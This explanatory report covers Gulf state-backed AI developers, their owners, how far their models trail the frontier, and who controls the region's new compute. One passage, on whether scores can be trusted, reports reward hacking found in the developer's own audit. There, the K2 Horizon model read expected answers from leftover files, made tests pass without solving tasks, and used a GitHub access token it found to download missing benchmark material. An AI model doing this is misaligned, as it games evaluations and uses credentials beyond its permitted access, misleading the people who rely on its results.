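# Gulf and other host-country AI developers: could they train frontier models on imported chips, and who would oversee them?

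## The developers, their owners and the basic concepts

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are building very large data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) and filling them with American chips. Foreign companies are the main customers, but both states also back organisations that train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, coding tools and AI agents. A *host-country developer* is an organisation that trains models in a country that imports its AI chips and where the largest data centres mainly serve foreign companies. The four main ones in the Gulf are G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and the Institute of Foundation Models, all in Abu Dhabi, the UAE's capital, and Humain in Saudi Arabia.

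None of them has yet produced a *frontier model*, meaning a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models available at the time. That standard rises as the leading companies release new systems, so a developer can improve every year without getting closer to it.

Each of the four has its own parent and its own leadership.

| Developer | Start | Owner or parent | Chair or head | Role | Main models |
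|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42, with its model company Inception42 (Inception until June 2026) | G42 2018; Inception 2017 | Investors include Mubadala, Silver Lake, Microsoft and the Dalio Family Office | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, chair of G42 | Data centres, cloud services and AI products | Jais, Seraj |
| Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | Parent council dates from 2020 | Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), a body of the Abu Dhabi government | Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, chair of ATRC (2024); Najwa Aaraj, chief executive of TII (2025) | Applied research in ten fields | Falcon |
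| Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) | May 2025 | Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) | Eric Xing, founder of IFM and president of MBZUAI | Research laboratory for language models | K2 |
| Humain | May 2025 | Public Investment Fund (PIF) 51%, Aramco 49% (November 2026) | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, chair at the launch; Tareq Amin, chief executive | Data centres, cloud services, models and applications | ALLaM |

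### Three separate bodies in Abu Dhabi

G42 is a commercial group with close ties to the state. Its chair, Sheikh Tahnoon, is Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi and, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024), the UAE's national security adviser. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, participants in the board's last meeting of 2025 included Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the state investor Mubadala; Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; and Egon Durban of the American investment firm Silver Lake. Microsoft is a minority shareholder in G42.

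The majority owner is harder to identify. G42's company page, *Invent a Better Everyday*, names four investors but doesn't give their stakes. A March 2026 copy of the Wikipedia article *G42 (company)* calls Sheikh Tahnoon the controlling shareholder, though a share register would be stronger evidence. The holdings may also change. In September 2026, Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* cited Bloomberg on exploratory talks between G42 and investors about raising billions of dollars.

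American officials worried that G42 was too close to the Chinese government, and the group faced spying allegations over its ties to a mobile phone app. It then promised to drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in December 2023, according to Fortune.

Inception, G42's model company, is slightly older than the group. Middle East AI News' *Inception42 advances Arabic AI for enterprise with Seraj* traces it to a research institute that opened in late 2017 and recruited researchers from universities such as Cambridge, MIT and Tsinghua. G42 merged it into its cloud company, Core42, in 2023, separated it again in August 2024 and shifted its focus towards products in 2025. It took the name Inception42 in June 2026.

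Inception's contracts show its turn towards products. In February 2026 the Department of Government Enablement (2026), an Abu Dhabi government body, hired the company to put AI into procurement and personnel work. Nofal (2026) reported in *الرئيس التنفيذي لـ«إنسبشن 42»* that in November 2026 Inception took on the job of connecting OpenAI's models to the data of ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company. A company with that kind of business can do well without ever training a frontier model.

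The Technology Innovation Institute is a government research centre. Law No. 14 of 2020, which appears in the 31 May issue of the Abu Dhabi Government's *The Official Gazette* (2020), created its parent, ATRC. According to a summary of the law by ASPIRE, another Abu Dhabi research body, ATRC is an independent legal entity affiliated to the Abu Dhabi Executive Council. A 2024 copy of ATRC's *Executive Board* page lists Sheikh Khaled, the Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi, as chair of both ATRC and the Executive Council. He still chaired the Executive Council in November 2026, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026).

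TII works on AI as well as cryptography, quantum technology, directed energy, propulsion and other fields. It trained its Falcon models on Amazon's cloud infrastructure, according to Amazon (2025), so at least some of its training has been on rented machines.

The Institute of Foundation Models belongs to a university, MBZUAI. According to MBZUAI (2026), the institute was founded in May 2025 and has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. Its first K2 model was K2, followed by K2-Think and K2 Think V2. It released K2 Horizon, a set of six models, on 3 September 2026.

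The three have made different safety promises, and a promise by G42 does not bind TII or the university. Newspapers often refer to all three as "the UAE" or "Abu Dhabi", which is a mistake when the subject is safety. In practice, though, their work sometimes overlaps. In December 2025 Inception, the American chip company Cerebras and the Institute of Foundation Models jointly announced Jais 2, an Arabic model with 70 billion parameters, as Zawya reported. A safety promise by G42 would cover only one of that model's three makers. Customers can also use K2 Horizon through Compass, the platform of G42's cloud company.

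MGX, another Abu Dhabi name that causes confusion, is an investment company that buys stakes in AI companies. Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs it, as Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026) noted in October 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) described MGX as a co-lead investor in Anthropic's February 2026 funding round. Such a stake may bring money and influence, but it does not give G42 or TII the ability to build Anthropic's models.

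### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has concentrated its AI effort in one company, Humain, which the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched on 12 May 2025. The fund's press release, circulated by OMalia (2025) in *Saudi Arabia's PIF launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse*, named Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as the company's chair. He is also prime minister and, according to PIF (2026), chair of the fund itself. The OECD's database of AI policies describes Humain as Saudi Arabia's national AI company (*HumAIn*, 2026).

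On 1 November 2026, the fund and Aramco, the state oil company, announced that Aramco had acquired 49% of Humain and that the fund kept 51%. Aramco is to contribute about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing and digital assets (Abdel Azim, 2026, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*). Humain has also begun preparing to sell shares to the public, but as of September it had set no date or size for the offering, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). A listing could matter for oversight because stock exchanges generally require companies to disclose more than a state fund has to.

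Humain has four lines of business: data centres, cloud platforms, models and applications. Its main model is ALLaM, an Arabic language model.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a network of numbers, called parameters or weights, that predicts what comes next in a text. Developers set those numbers in stages.

*Pre-training* comes first and has traditionally used most of the computing power. The developer collects a huge body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and many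 facts, but it only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

*Post-training* turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it to imitate examples of good answers. They also have people or other models judge which of two answers is better, and train the model to produce the preferred kind. Much of a model's safety behaviour, such as refusing to help with a weapon, comes from this stage.

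*Reinforcement learning* is the part of post-training that has grown most in recent years. The model attempts a task many times, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a programming job with automatic tests. A grader scores the attempts, and training makes the steps in the successful ones more likely. Developers use this method to produce models that reason at length and carry out long jobs on a computer. It requires a large stock of tasks that a program can grade reliably, and building that stock takes skill.

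### Training compute

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of the kind computers do on decimal numbers. A simple rule gives a good estimate for pre-training:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two operations (one multiplication and one addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

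G42 said the first Jais model, for example, had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 116 billion Arabic tokens and 279 billion English ones, or 395 billion in all. If the model saw each token once, its training compute was 6 × 13 billion × 395 billion, or about 3 × 10²² FLOP. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens quadruples the compute.

The word "active" in the rule matters because of a design called *mixture of experts*. An ordinary, "dense" model uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and a small router that sends each token to a few of them, so only some of the parameters, the active ones, are used for that token. The largest K2 Horizon model has 375 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active. By the rule, training it takes about a sixteenth as much computation per token as training a dense model of the same total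 size. The design doesn't reduce the memory needed for the parameters, because the chips still have to hold all 375 billion.

The estimate does not cover reinforcement learning, which needs a different calculation because the model must generate a great many attempts before it can learn from them. It also excludes the experiments and failed runs that come before a successful one, so a laboratory with just enough chips for the final run would not have enough to work out how to design it.

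### Open models and borrowed ones

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an *open-weight model*, such as Jais 2. A *fully open model* also comes with its code, training records, and training data or data recipes, so that others can check how the developer made it and try to reproduce it. MBZUAI released K2 Horizon with weights, code, training data and methodology. With either kind of model, the developer cannot recall copies, and other people can train them further, including to stop them refusing requests.

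The developers also differ in how much of their models they build themselves. *Continued pre-training* means training an existing base model further on new text, for example Arabic. It costs a small fraction of a full training run because the base model has already learned most of what it needs. One Jais model started from Llama 2, an open-weight model by the American company Meta, according to OSAI Index's *Jais* entry. Seraj, which Inception42 launched in 2026, starts from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Inception42 and Microsoft trained it further on selected Arabic material, and Middle East AI News described it as the main Arabic-first model on the Compass platform. Jais 2 was built from scratch. A developer that builds on another company's model inherits most of its abilities and limits, and needs the owner's permission if the model is closed, as GPT-4.1 is.

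*Distillation* is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer puts many questions to the stronger model, collects the answers, often with the reasoning that led to them, and uses them as training examples. This transfers some of the stronger model's skill at low cost. It works even when the stronger model's weights are secret, although companies that sell access to such models commonly forbid customers to use the answers to build competing models.

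### What chips do not provide

Unlike most start-ups, a state-backed developer in the Gulf has investors willing to wait for returns, cheap energy and a government that wants to be a customer. To train a frontier model, it must also control the chips, and a data centre in its country may be filled with other organisations' work. It needs some of the few researchers who have run very large training jobs. The Institute of Foundation Models' offices in Silicon Valley and Paris suggest that some of them will not move to Abu Dhabi. It also needs good data and well-made reinforcement learning tasks, most of which the leading companies keep to themselves.

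Its owners also have to want to build a frontier model, when buying access to one is easier. Abu Dhabi signed agreements with OpenAI on 2 November 2026 covering government services and education, The National reported, and a government that can use the best American models may see little reason to spend billions on matching them. The case for building is independence, because a foreign supplier can raise its prices or cut off access, and its own government can order it to. When K2 Horizon came out, Xing described building AI as a national ambition, calling the UAE "a country that decided to build AI rather than wait for it".

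If one of these developers succeeded in training a frontier model, that model could help people attack computer networks or make biological weapons, and someone would have to judge whether the developer's tests and safeguards were good enough. In most countries the government would do this. Here the government, or a member of the ruling family, is already in charge of the developer. Sheikh Khaled has chaired both the council that runs TII and the executive body above it. Sheikh Tahnoon has been both chairman of G42 and national security adviser, and the Saudi prime minister chairs the fund that controls Humain. Such owners could halt a dangerous project faster than any regulator in Europe or America. It is much less clear who could make them halt it if they wanted to continue, or who outside would know that there was something to halt.

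## How far Gulf models are behind the frontier

K2 Horizon is the strongest language model that a Gulf developer has trained from scratch. When the Institute of Foundation Models released it on 3 September 2026, it was at least six months behind the best closed models, which outsiders can only use as a service because the owners keep the weights. The Falcon, Jais and ALLaM models are almost certainly further behind, although some of them do well against other small or Arabic models.

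These judgements rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks go out of date quickly because once the best models all score near the top, testers can no longer tell them apart and replace the test with a harder one. This happened several times in the second half of 2026, which is why K2 Horizon has two very different scores on the same index.

### K2 Horizon against its chosen rivals

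The largest K2 Horizon model, with 375 billion parameters, is the one to compare with the frontier. The Institute published the model's results in a model card, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, and a technical paper, the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026). For comparison, the Institute chose four open-weight models (GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3 from China, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and Inkling) and three closed ones (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5).

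| Benchmark | What it tests | K2 Horizon | Best of the four open rivals | Range of the three closed rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 87.3 | 92.9 | 89.6–91.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 32.0 | 41.1 | 38.5–41.3 |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 8.6 | 20.9 | 16.9–22.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Jobs done by typing commands into a computer | 70.2 | 77.9 | 75.7–80.9 |
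| SciCode | Programming for scientific research | 42.7 | 50.5 | 50.1–53.6 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | Long tasks that need several software tools | 65.3 | 59.9 | 64.8–71.6 |
| τ³-Banking | Customer service for a bank | 34.0 | 34.6 | 28.7–37.3 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Recall of facts | 23.0 | 41.6 | 40.1–45.5 |
| GDPval-AA | Professional work, as an Elo rating | 1,441 | 1,498 | 1,503–1,584 |

K2 Horizon does best at office-style jobs with software tools. It beat both GPT-5.6 models on the banking test and all four open rivals on Toolathlon. Its lead of half a percentage point over GPT-5.6 Terra on Toolathlon means little, because the benchmark has 108 tasks and the gap is about half a task.

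It is much weaker in science and general knowledge. Its CritPt score is half that of the weakest closed rival, and it recalls facts correctly about half as often as the closed models do. It is better at avoiding made-up answers, which AA-Omniscience measures separately. It scored 74.7 on that measure, against 60.6 for Claude Sonnet 5 and about 10 or less for the two GPT models. Some users will prefer fewer made-up answers even with weaker recall, but this doesn't help the model solve hard physics problems.

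The Elo figures in the last row come from judges' choices between pairs of answers. By the usual Elo formula, a judge would prefer K2 Horizon's everyday professional work to Claude Sonnet 5's about 31% of the time, or 1 / (1 + 10^(143/400)), and to GPT-5.6 Terra's about 41% of the time.

The Institute's choice of closed rivals makes K2 Horizon look closer to the frontier than it is. The Institute describes those rivals as frontier models, but both companies had stronger ones on sale by September. K2 Horizon scored 32.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, while the testing company Artificial Analysis measured 55.5 for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9 for Claude Opus 5. That puts K2 Horizon about 23 points behind, compared with seven to nine in the Institute's table.

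K2 Horizon also trails on Terminal-Bench 2.1, although the size of the gap depends on who ran the test. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 91.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 89.9%, about 20 points above K2 Horizon. The Institute's own runs put an earlier Claude model, Fable 5, at 80.4%, only ten points above K2 Horizon. The two companies tested different Claude models and may also have used different software to connect the model to the computer, which can change a score by several points.

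The flagship's results table in *K2-Horizon* also omits Qwen 3.8 27B, an open Chinese model with 27 billion parameters, about a fourteenth of K2 Horizon's total. The Institute compared Qwen only with its own 32-billion-parameter model. The two tables have nine scores in common, and Qwen is ahead of K2 Horizon on six of them, including Terminal-Bench (79.8 against 70.2) and the banking test (48.0 against 34.0). K2 Horizon is ahead on CritPt and on both parts of AA-Omniscience. K2 Horizon is a mixture-of-experts model with 23 billion active parameters, so it takes about as much compute per token as the dense Qwen model, and the comparison is fair on that count. The result also shows that model size alone does not explain the Institute's distance from the best Chinese laboratories.

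### Why K2 Horizon scored both 47 and 31

The *Intelligence Index* is a weighted average of results from several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, so the Index is a useful check on developers' own claims. Artificial Analysis gave K2 Horizon a score of 47 on the day of the model's release, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). In late October, Artificial Analysis' page for the model, *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, showed a score of 31.

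The model had not got worse. Artificial Analysis had changed the tests.

| Index version | In force | K2 Horizon | Other results on the same version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | From 6 August 2026 | 47 | Claude Opus 5: 63; Muse Spark 1.3: 62; Qwen 3.8 27B: 52 |
| 4.2 | From 4 September 2026 | – | Claude Fable 5.1 in first place |
| 4.3 | By 24 October 2026 | 31 (probable version) | Best open-weight model 3 points behind the leader |
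| 5.0 | From 27 October 2026 | – | Claude Fable 5.2: 65; Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46; Muse Wonder: 44 |

The first score is from version 4.1.1, because Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 the day after K2 Horizon came out. Version 4.2 added two harder tests of office work and dropped GPQA Diamond, on which K2 Horizon had scored 87.3, because that test no longer separated the best models. Artificial Analysis then announced version 4.3, which replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the much harder Terminal-Bench 4.0 and swapped the banking test, one of K2 Horizon's best results, for another test of business software.

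The page showing 31 does not give a version number, but the date and the list of tests fit version 4.3. Raschka (2026), a researcher who keeps a public gallery of language models, recorded version 4.3.2 as current on 24 October.

The new Terminal-Bench shows how much such a change can matter. In Cognition's table, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 is only about three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on version 2.1 (88.3% against 91.4%), which had become too easy to show the difference between them. On version 4, Kimi K3 is about 34 points behind (21.5% against 55.8%).

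Comparing scores from different versions leads to mistakes. On version 4.1.1, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62, 15 points more than Abu Dhabi's K2 Horizon, which scored 47. A later Meta model, Muse Wonder, scored 44 in November, but that was on version 5, so its lower score doesn't show that Abu Dhabi has overtaken Meta.

The fair comparison is therefore on version 4.1.1. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced that version in August, Claude Opus 5 led with 63, 16 points ahead of K2 Horizon. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on 1 September, so K2 Horizon trailed the best open-weight model by roughly 13 points.

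K2 Horizon did better against American open-weight models. In mid-October, Artificial Analysis ranked an Nvidia model first among them, with a score of 26. K2 Horizon scored 31, probably on the same version of the index. Amazon has since released a stronger American open-weight model, Ergo.

A comparison with today's leaders is rougher. On version 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave a score of 32 to GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best open-weight models then available for download. K2 Horizon had trailed the older GLM-5.2 by six points on version 4.1.1, so it would probably score below 32 on version 5, less than half of Claude Fable 5.2's 65.

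### The gap in months

Analysts often convert a gap in points into a gap in time by finding the first closed model that reached the same score on the same version of the index, then counting the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) applied this method to open-weight models in June, using version 4.1 of the index. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, no later than early March 2026.

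K2 Horizon scored 47, lower than that, so a closed model had passed its level by early March, six months before K2 Horizon's release on 3 September. Six months is the minimum gap, because an earlier closed model may have reached 47 first.

A more realistic figure needs two adjustments. Version 4.1.1 was slightly more generous than version 4.1. GLM-5.2 went from 51 to 53, judging by the scores that Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted in August. K2 Horizon's 47 is then worth about 45 on the older version. The second adjustment is for the speed of the frontier, which rose from 51 in early March to 60 by mid-June, when Claude Fable 5 held the lead. That is about 2.6 points a month. If closed models had been improving at the same speed before March, they would have passed 45 around the end of 2025:

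gap at release ≈ 6 months + (51 − 45) / 2.6 per month ≈ 8 months

This is only a rough estimate, since scores rise in jumps when companies release new models. Six to eight months is a reasonable range.

Among other open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026 and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). K2 Horizon at its release was about as far behind as Ergo, or somewhat further, and clearly further behind than the best Chinese model. By 3 December it was nine to eleven months behind, and the Institute will have to release another model to stop the gap growing.

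Other measures of the open-weight lag give different answers:

- Epoch AI, a research group, found an average of four months since January 2026, using its own index of model capability.
- Mozilla got 4.4 months from data on how long a task models can complete.
- In hacking and other cybersecurity skills the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

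The type of test makes a large difference. *How far behind are open models?* compared results from nine public benchmarks with results from eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index points the same way. About 60% of it depends on private tests or hidden answers, and the best open-weight model fell from three points behind the leader to 12. (Version 5 is also harder and covers different skills, so secrecy may not explain all of that.)

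K2 Horizon could easily be further behind the frontier than the estimated six to eight months, because that estimate comes from an older version of the Index with fewer private tests.

The Institute is nonetheless improving fast. K2 Horizon scored 30 points more than the Institute's previous model, presumably the 70-billion-parameter K2 Think V2, which must have scored about 17. Closed models gained far less over the same period, so the Institute made up much of the gap. The last part of the gap is usually harder to close, because a developer near the frontier has fewer published methods to copy and fewer stronger models to learn from.

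### Falcon, Jais and ALLaM

The other Gulf models are smaller, and their developers mostly make different claims about them. The largest model in TII's 2025 Falcon-H1 family has 34 billion parameters, and TII said it matched open models about twice its size. Falcon-H1R 7B, from January 2026, is a small model trained to reason at length, and it performs best in mathematics. Jais 2 and ALLaM 34B are built for Arabic.

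A model that leads among small models performs well for its number of parameters. Such a model is useful on a phone or a hospital's own server, and building one takes real skill. But comparisons among small models exclude every frontier model.

A small version of K2 Horizon shows that a model can beat similar models at mathematics and still be far behind the frontier. The version with 3.7 billion parameters scored 90.8% on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition for American school students, ahead of similar models from Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia. A headline could fairly call that result world-class, but the same model scored 14.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, a quarter of what the leading Claude models got, and 39.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Competition problems are ideal for reinforcement learning because they are short and have a single numerical answer, and even very small models have become good at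 them. A strong mathematics score for Falcon-H1R 7B is therefore limited evidence of how close it is to the frontier.

Small size doesn't fully explain a low score either. Qwen 3.8 27B, which is smaller than ALLaM 34B and the largest Falcon-H1 model, scored 52 on the Intelligence Index in August 2026. K2 Horizon scored 47 two weeks later.

Arabic rankings test whether a model writes good Arabic, understands dialects and knows the region's history, religion and law. A model can do all this very well and still be unable to repair a large computer program. If a ranking includes only open or Arabic-focused models, first place also doesn't show how the winner compares with Claude or GPT, which handle Arabic too.

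A model that ranks low on the Intelligence Index may still be good at Arabic. The Index consists mainly of English text, and Artificial Analysis tests other languages, including Arabic, separately with about 400 multiple-choice questions each. Those questions are enough to identify a model that can barely handle the language, but they won't show which of two good models writes a better letter to a ministry in Riyadh.

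Inception42 helped to build Jais 2 but based its newer Arabic model, Seraj, on GPT-4.1. This is some evidence that the company did not consider Jais 2 the best base for Arabic products, though it may have chosen GPT-4.1 for commercial reasons, since Microsoft was its partner.

### Can the scores be trusted?

A model can pass a test without doing the task properly, by getting the score in a way the test's designers did not intend. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. The Institute looked for it in K2 Horizon's Terminal-Bench results and published its findings in *K2-Horizon*.

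The benchmark has 89 tasks, and K2 Horizon attempted each one eight times, passing 500 of the 712 attempts (70.2%). The Institute then used another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check whether each pass was a real solution, giving it the task, a reference solution and the full record of the attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 24 of the passes (4.8%). Counting those as failures lowers the score to 66.9%.

In eight of the 24 cases, K2 Horizon read the expected answer in files left over from setting up the task. In others, it copied a fix from a public code repository or used correct answers hidden in the files it was given. In two, it got the tests to pass without solving the task. In one case, it accidentally deleted the data it was meant to recover. It then found an access token for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, used the site to identify the benchmark, and downloaded the missing material.

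The correction is small, and K2 Horizon stays second among the five open-weight models on that test even if the others keep their unaudited scores. A judge model can miss cases, so 4.8% may be too low. But few developers publish an audit that lowers their own headline number, and this one makes the Institute's other results more believable.

A bigger reservation is that K2 Horizon's gain on this test partly reflects familiarity with one piece of software. Before the last stage of training, the model passed only 46.1% of attempts. In that stage the Institute trained it on examples of agents working in Terminus-2, the software that connects a model to the computer in this benchmark. The model learned to format its commands correctly and to wait when the screen did not change, and its pass rate rose to 70.2%. This training is legitimate, and waiting for a slow program is a useful skill, but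 a user with a different set-up may see less of the 24-point gain.

The small models' best result needs more caution. K2 Horizon's 7-billion-parameter version solved 72.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems, while its nearest rival solved 50.8%. The Institute cut off internet access during the test so the model could not look up the published fixes, but those fixes could still have been in its training data. OpenAI, which created this version of the benchmark, stopped using it because models had been trained on the problems and some of the tests were faulty (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The Institute tested its largest model on SWE-bench Pro, also without internet access, and it scored 42.6%, fourth among five open-weight models.

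An earlier model from the Institute had drawn sharper criticism. When the Institute released K2 Think in September 2025, it claimed that the model, with 32 billion parameters, could rival far larger ones in mathematics. Within days, researchers at ETH Zurich published a post called *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think*. They had found some of the test problems in the model's training data. They also objected that the Institute had scored K2 Think on the best of three answers, chosen with help from another model, while giving its rivals one try and running some of them at weaker settings. When the researchers compared the models on equal terms, K2 Think's advantage disappeared.

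K2 Horizon's results are better supported. Artificial Analysis ran its own tests to produce the score of 47. The Institute has also published the model's training data, so anyone can search it for test questions, which isn't possible with GPT, Claude or most open-weight models.

It also built a new test on which its own model did poorly. In MathErrataBench, models have to find 717 known errors in 200 mathematics papers. Most of the errors were identified from corrections that the authors later made. K2 Horizon found 35.7% of them and came eighth out of 11 models. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4%, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, found 51.5%. Astra had an advantage because it listed about 15 suspected errors per paper, while the others listed between two and seven, and the scoring did not penalise false alarms. But three other leading closed models without that advantage found between 52% and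 54%.

On this benchmark, the Institute's K2 Horizon found about two-thirds as many errors as most of the leading closed models and fewer than half as many as the best one. This is one of the cleaner comparisons available, because K2 Horizon had no special training for the benchmark, which was too new for other developers to have prepared for it.

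## Who gets the computing power in the Gulf campuses

More computing power would help a Gulf developer catch up, and the region is building a great deal of it, but mostly for American companies. The largest project, in Abu Dhabi, is planned to have 5 gigawatts of data centres. In November 2025 the US government authorised G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips, which would use about 2% of those 5 gigawatts. It has since dropped that limit, but only until April 2027, and how many chips G42 has bought is not public. Humain received the same authorisation in 2025 and has promised a good part of its planned capacity in Saudi Arabia to American customers.

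A data centre's location is a poor guide to who can train models there. One organisation may own the land and supply the electricity, while others construct the buildings, run the computers and rent them. The US government must also permit the export of the chips, and it may grant that permission to any of these organisations. A local developer controls computing power only if it can decide what the chips work on for months at a time without losing its place to another customer.

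Companies usually describe data centres by their electrical power. Humain's plans make it possible to convert power into a rough number of chips. According to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), the company expected 84 megawatts to hold about 27,000 chips:

power per chip ≈ 84 MW / 27,000 ≈ 3.1 kilowatts

At that rate, 1 gigawatt can power about 320,000 chips. This is approximate, because Humain's figure covers two generations of Nvidia chips and data centres differ in how much power they use for cooling and networking.

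### Stargate UAE and the larger campus

The presidents of the UAE and the United States attended the unveiling of the UAE–US AI Campus on 15 May 2025. The plan was for 5 gigawatts of data centres on a 10-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build the campus and operate it with several American companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

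According to the same press release, the computing power was reserved for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". *Hyperscalers* are companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, that run the largest cloud data centres. G42's cloud company, Core42, could qualify as an approved provider, but the release mentioned no share set aside for local developers.

Nuclear, solar and gas plants are to supply the power. At full capacity, the campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). This implies a national demand of about 20 gigawatts. Because the campus would need such a large share, nobody could build all of it without the state's support. The owner of the land and the price G42 pays for electricity do not appear to be public.

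The first part of the campus is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, which will cost $30 billion. G42 is building it for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, and Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also involved, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). G42's role is therefore closer to that of a property developer and landlord than an AI laboratory. It is not clear who owns the chips or how OpenAI and Oracle divide them.

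Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the world's most advanced models. That would give the country wide access to AI, but through American models operated by American companies.

Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December 2026 that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. By the conversion above, they have room for about 64,000 chips, nearly twice as many as the US government authorised for G42 in 2025. The buildings may not yet have all their chips, and the number now running is not public. The developer was also about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, another emirate.

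Microsoft has its own computing capacity in the UAE, outside Stargate. In November 2025 it and G42 announced a further 200 megawatts, which G42's data-centre business, Khazna, was to supply. The two companies have been partners since 2024, when the Biden administration supported their deal, according to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*. G42 earns money from Microsoft's data centres and Microsoft owns part of G42, but Microsoft decides which customers use its cloud.

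### G42's reported one-fifth share

The best-known figure for the local share comes from a draft agreement in May 2025. Two sources told Reuters that the draft would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027, and possibly until 2030 (Malay Mail, 2025). G42 would get 20% of them, or 100,000 a year, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would get the rest.

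Bloomberg's sources described the same split in Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). They put G42's total over the life of the deal at the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip.

An earlier American plan would have allowed far fewer advanced chips, about 100,000 a year, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). G42's fifth of the new total equaled that entire amount. Some American officials thought that Washington had received too little in return, especially on China, and that the May agreement lacked detailed security conditions.

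The two governments do not appear to have ever made the split binding. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE, but this was an expectation rather than a quota. The official announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, refers to joint commitments. The governments may have agreed on numbers in private, but the American export rule that has governed these shipments since July 2026 contains no percentages or annual totals.

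The first licences also departed from the split. In October 2025 the US government allowed Nvidia to ship chips worth tens of billions of dollars to the UAE, all for data centres that American companies would operate. G42 got none of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. The following month, the US authorised G42 to receive about a third of its reported yearly share.

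The UAE has also promised to fund data centres in the United States that are at least as large and powerful as its own, according to a White House statement quoted in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. If it keeps this promise, it will have to fund at least one gigawatt there for every gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, which leaves less money for training models at home.

### Export licences for G42 and Humain

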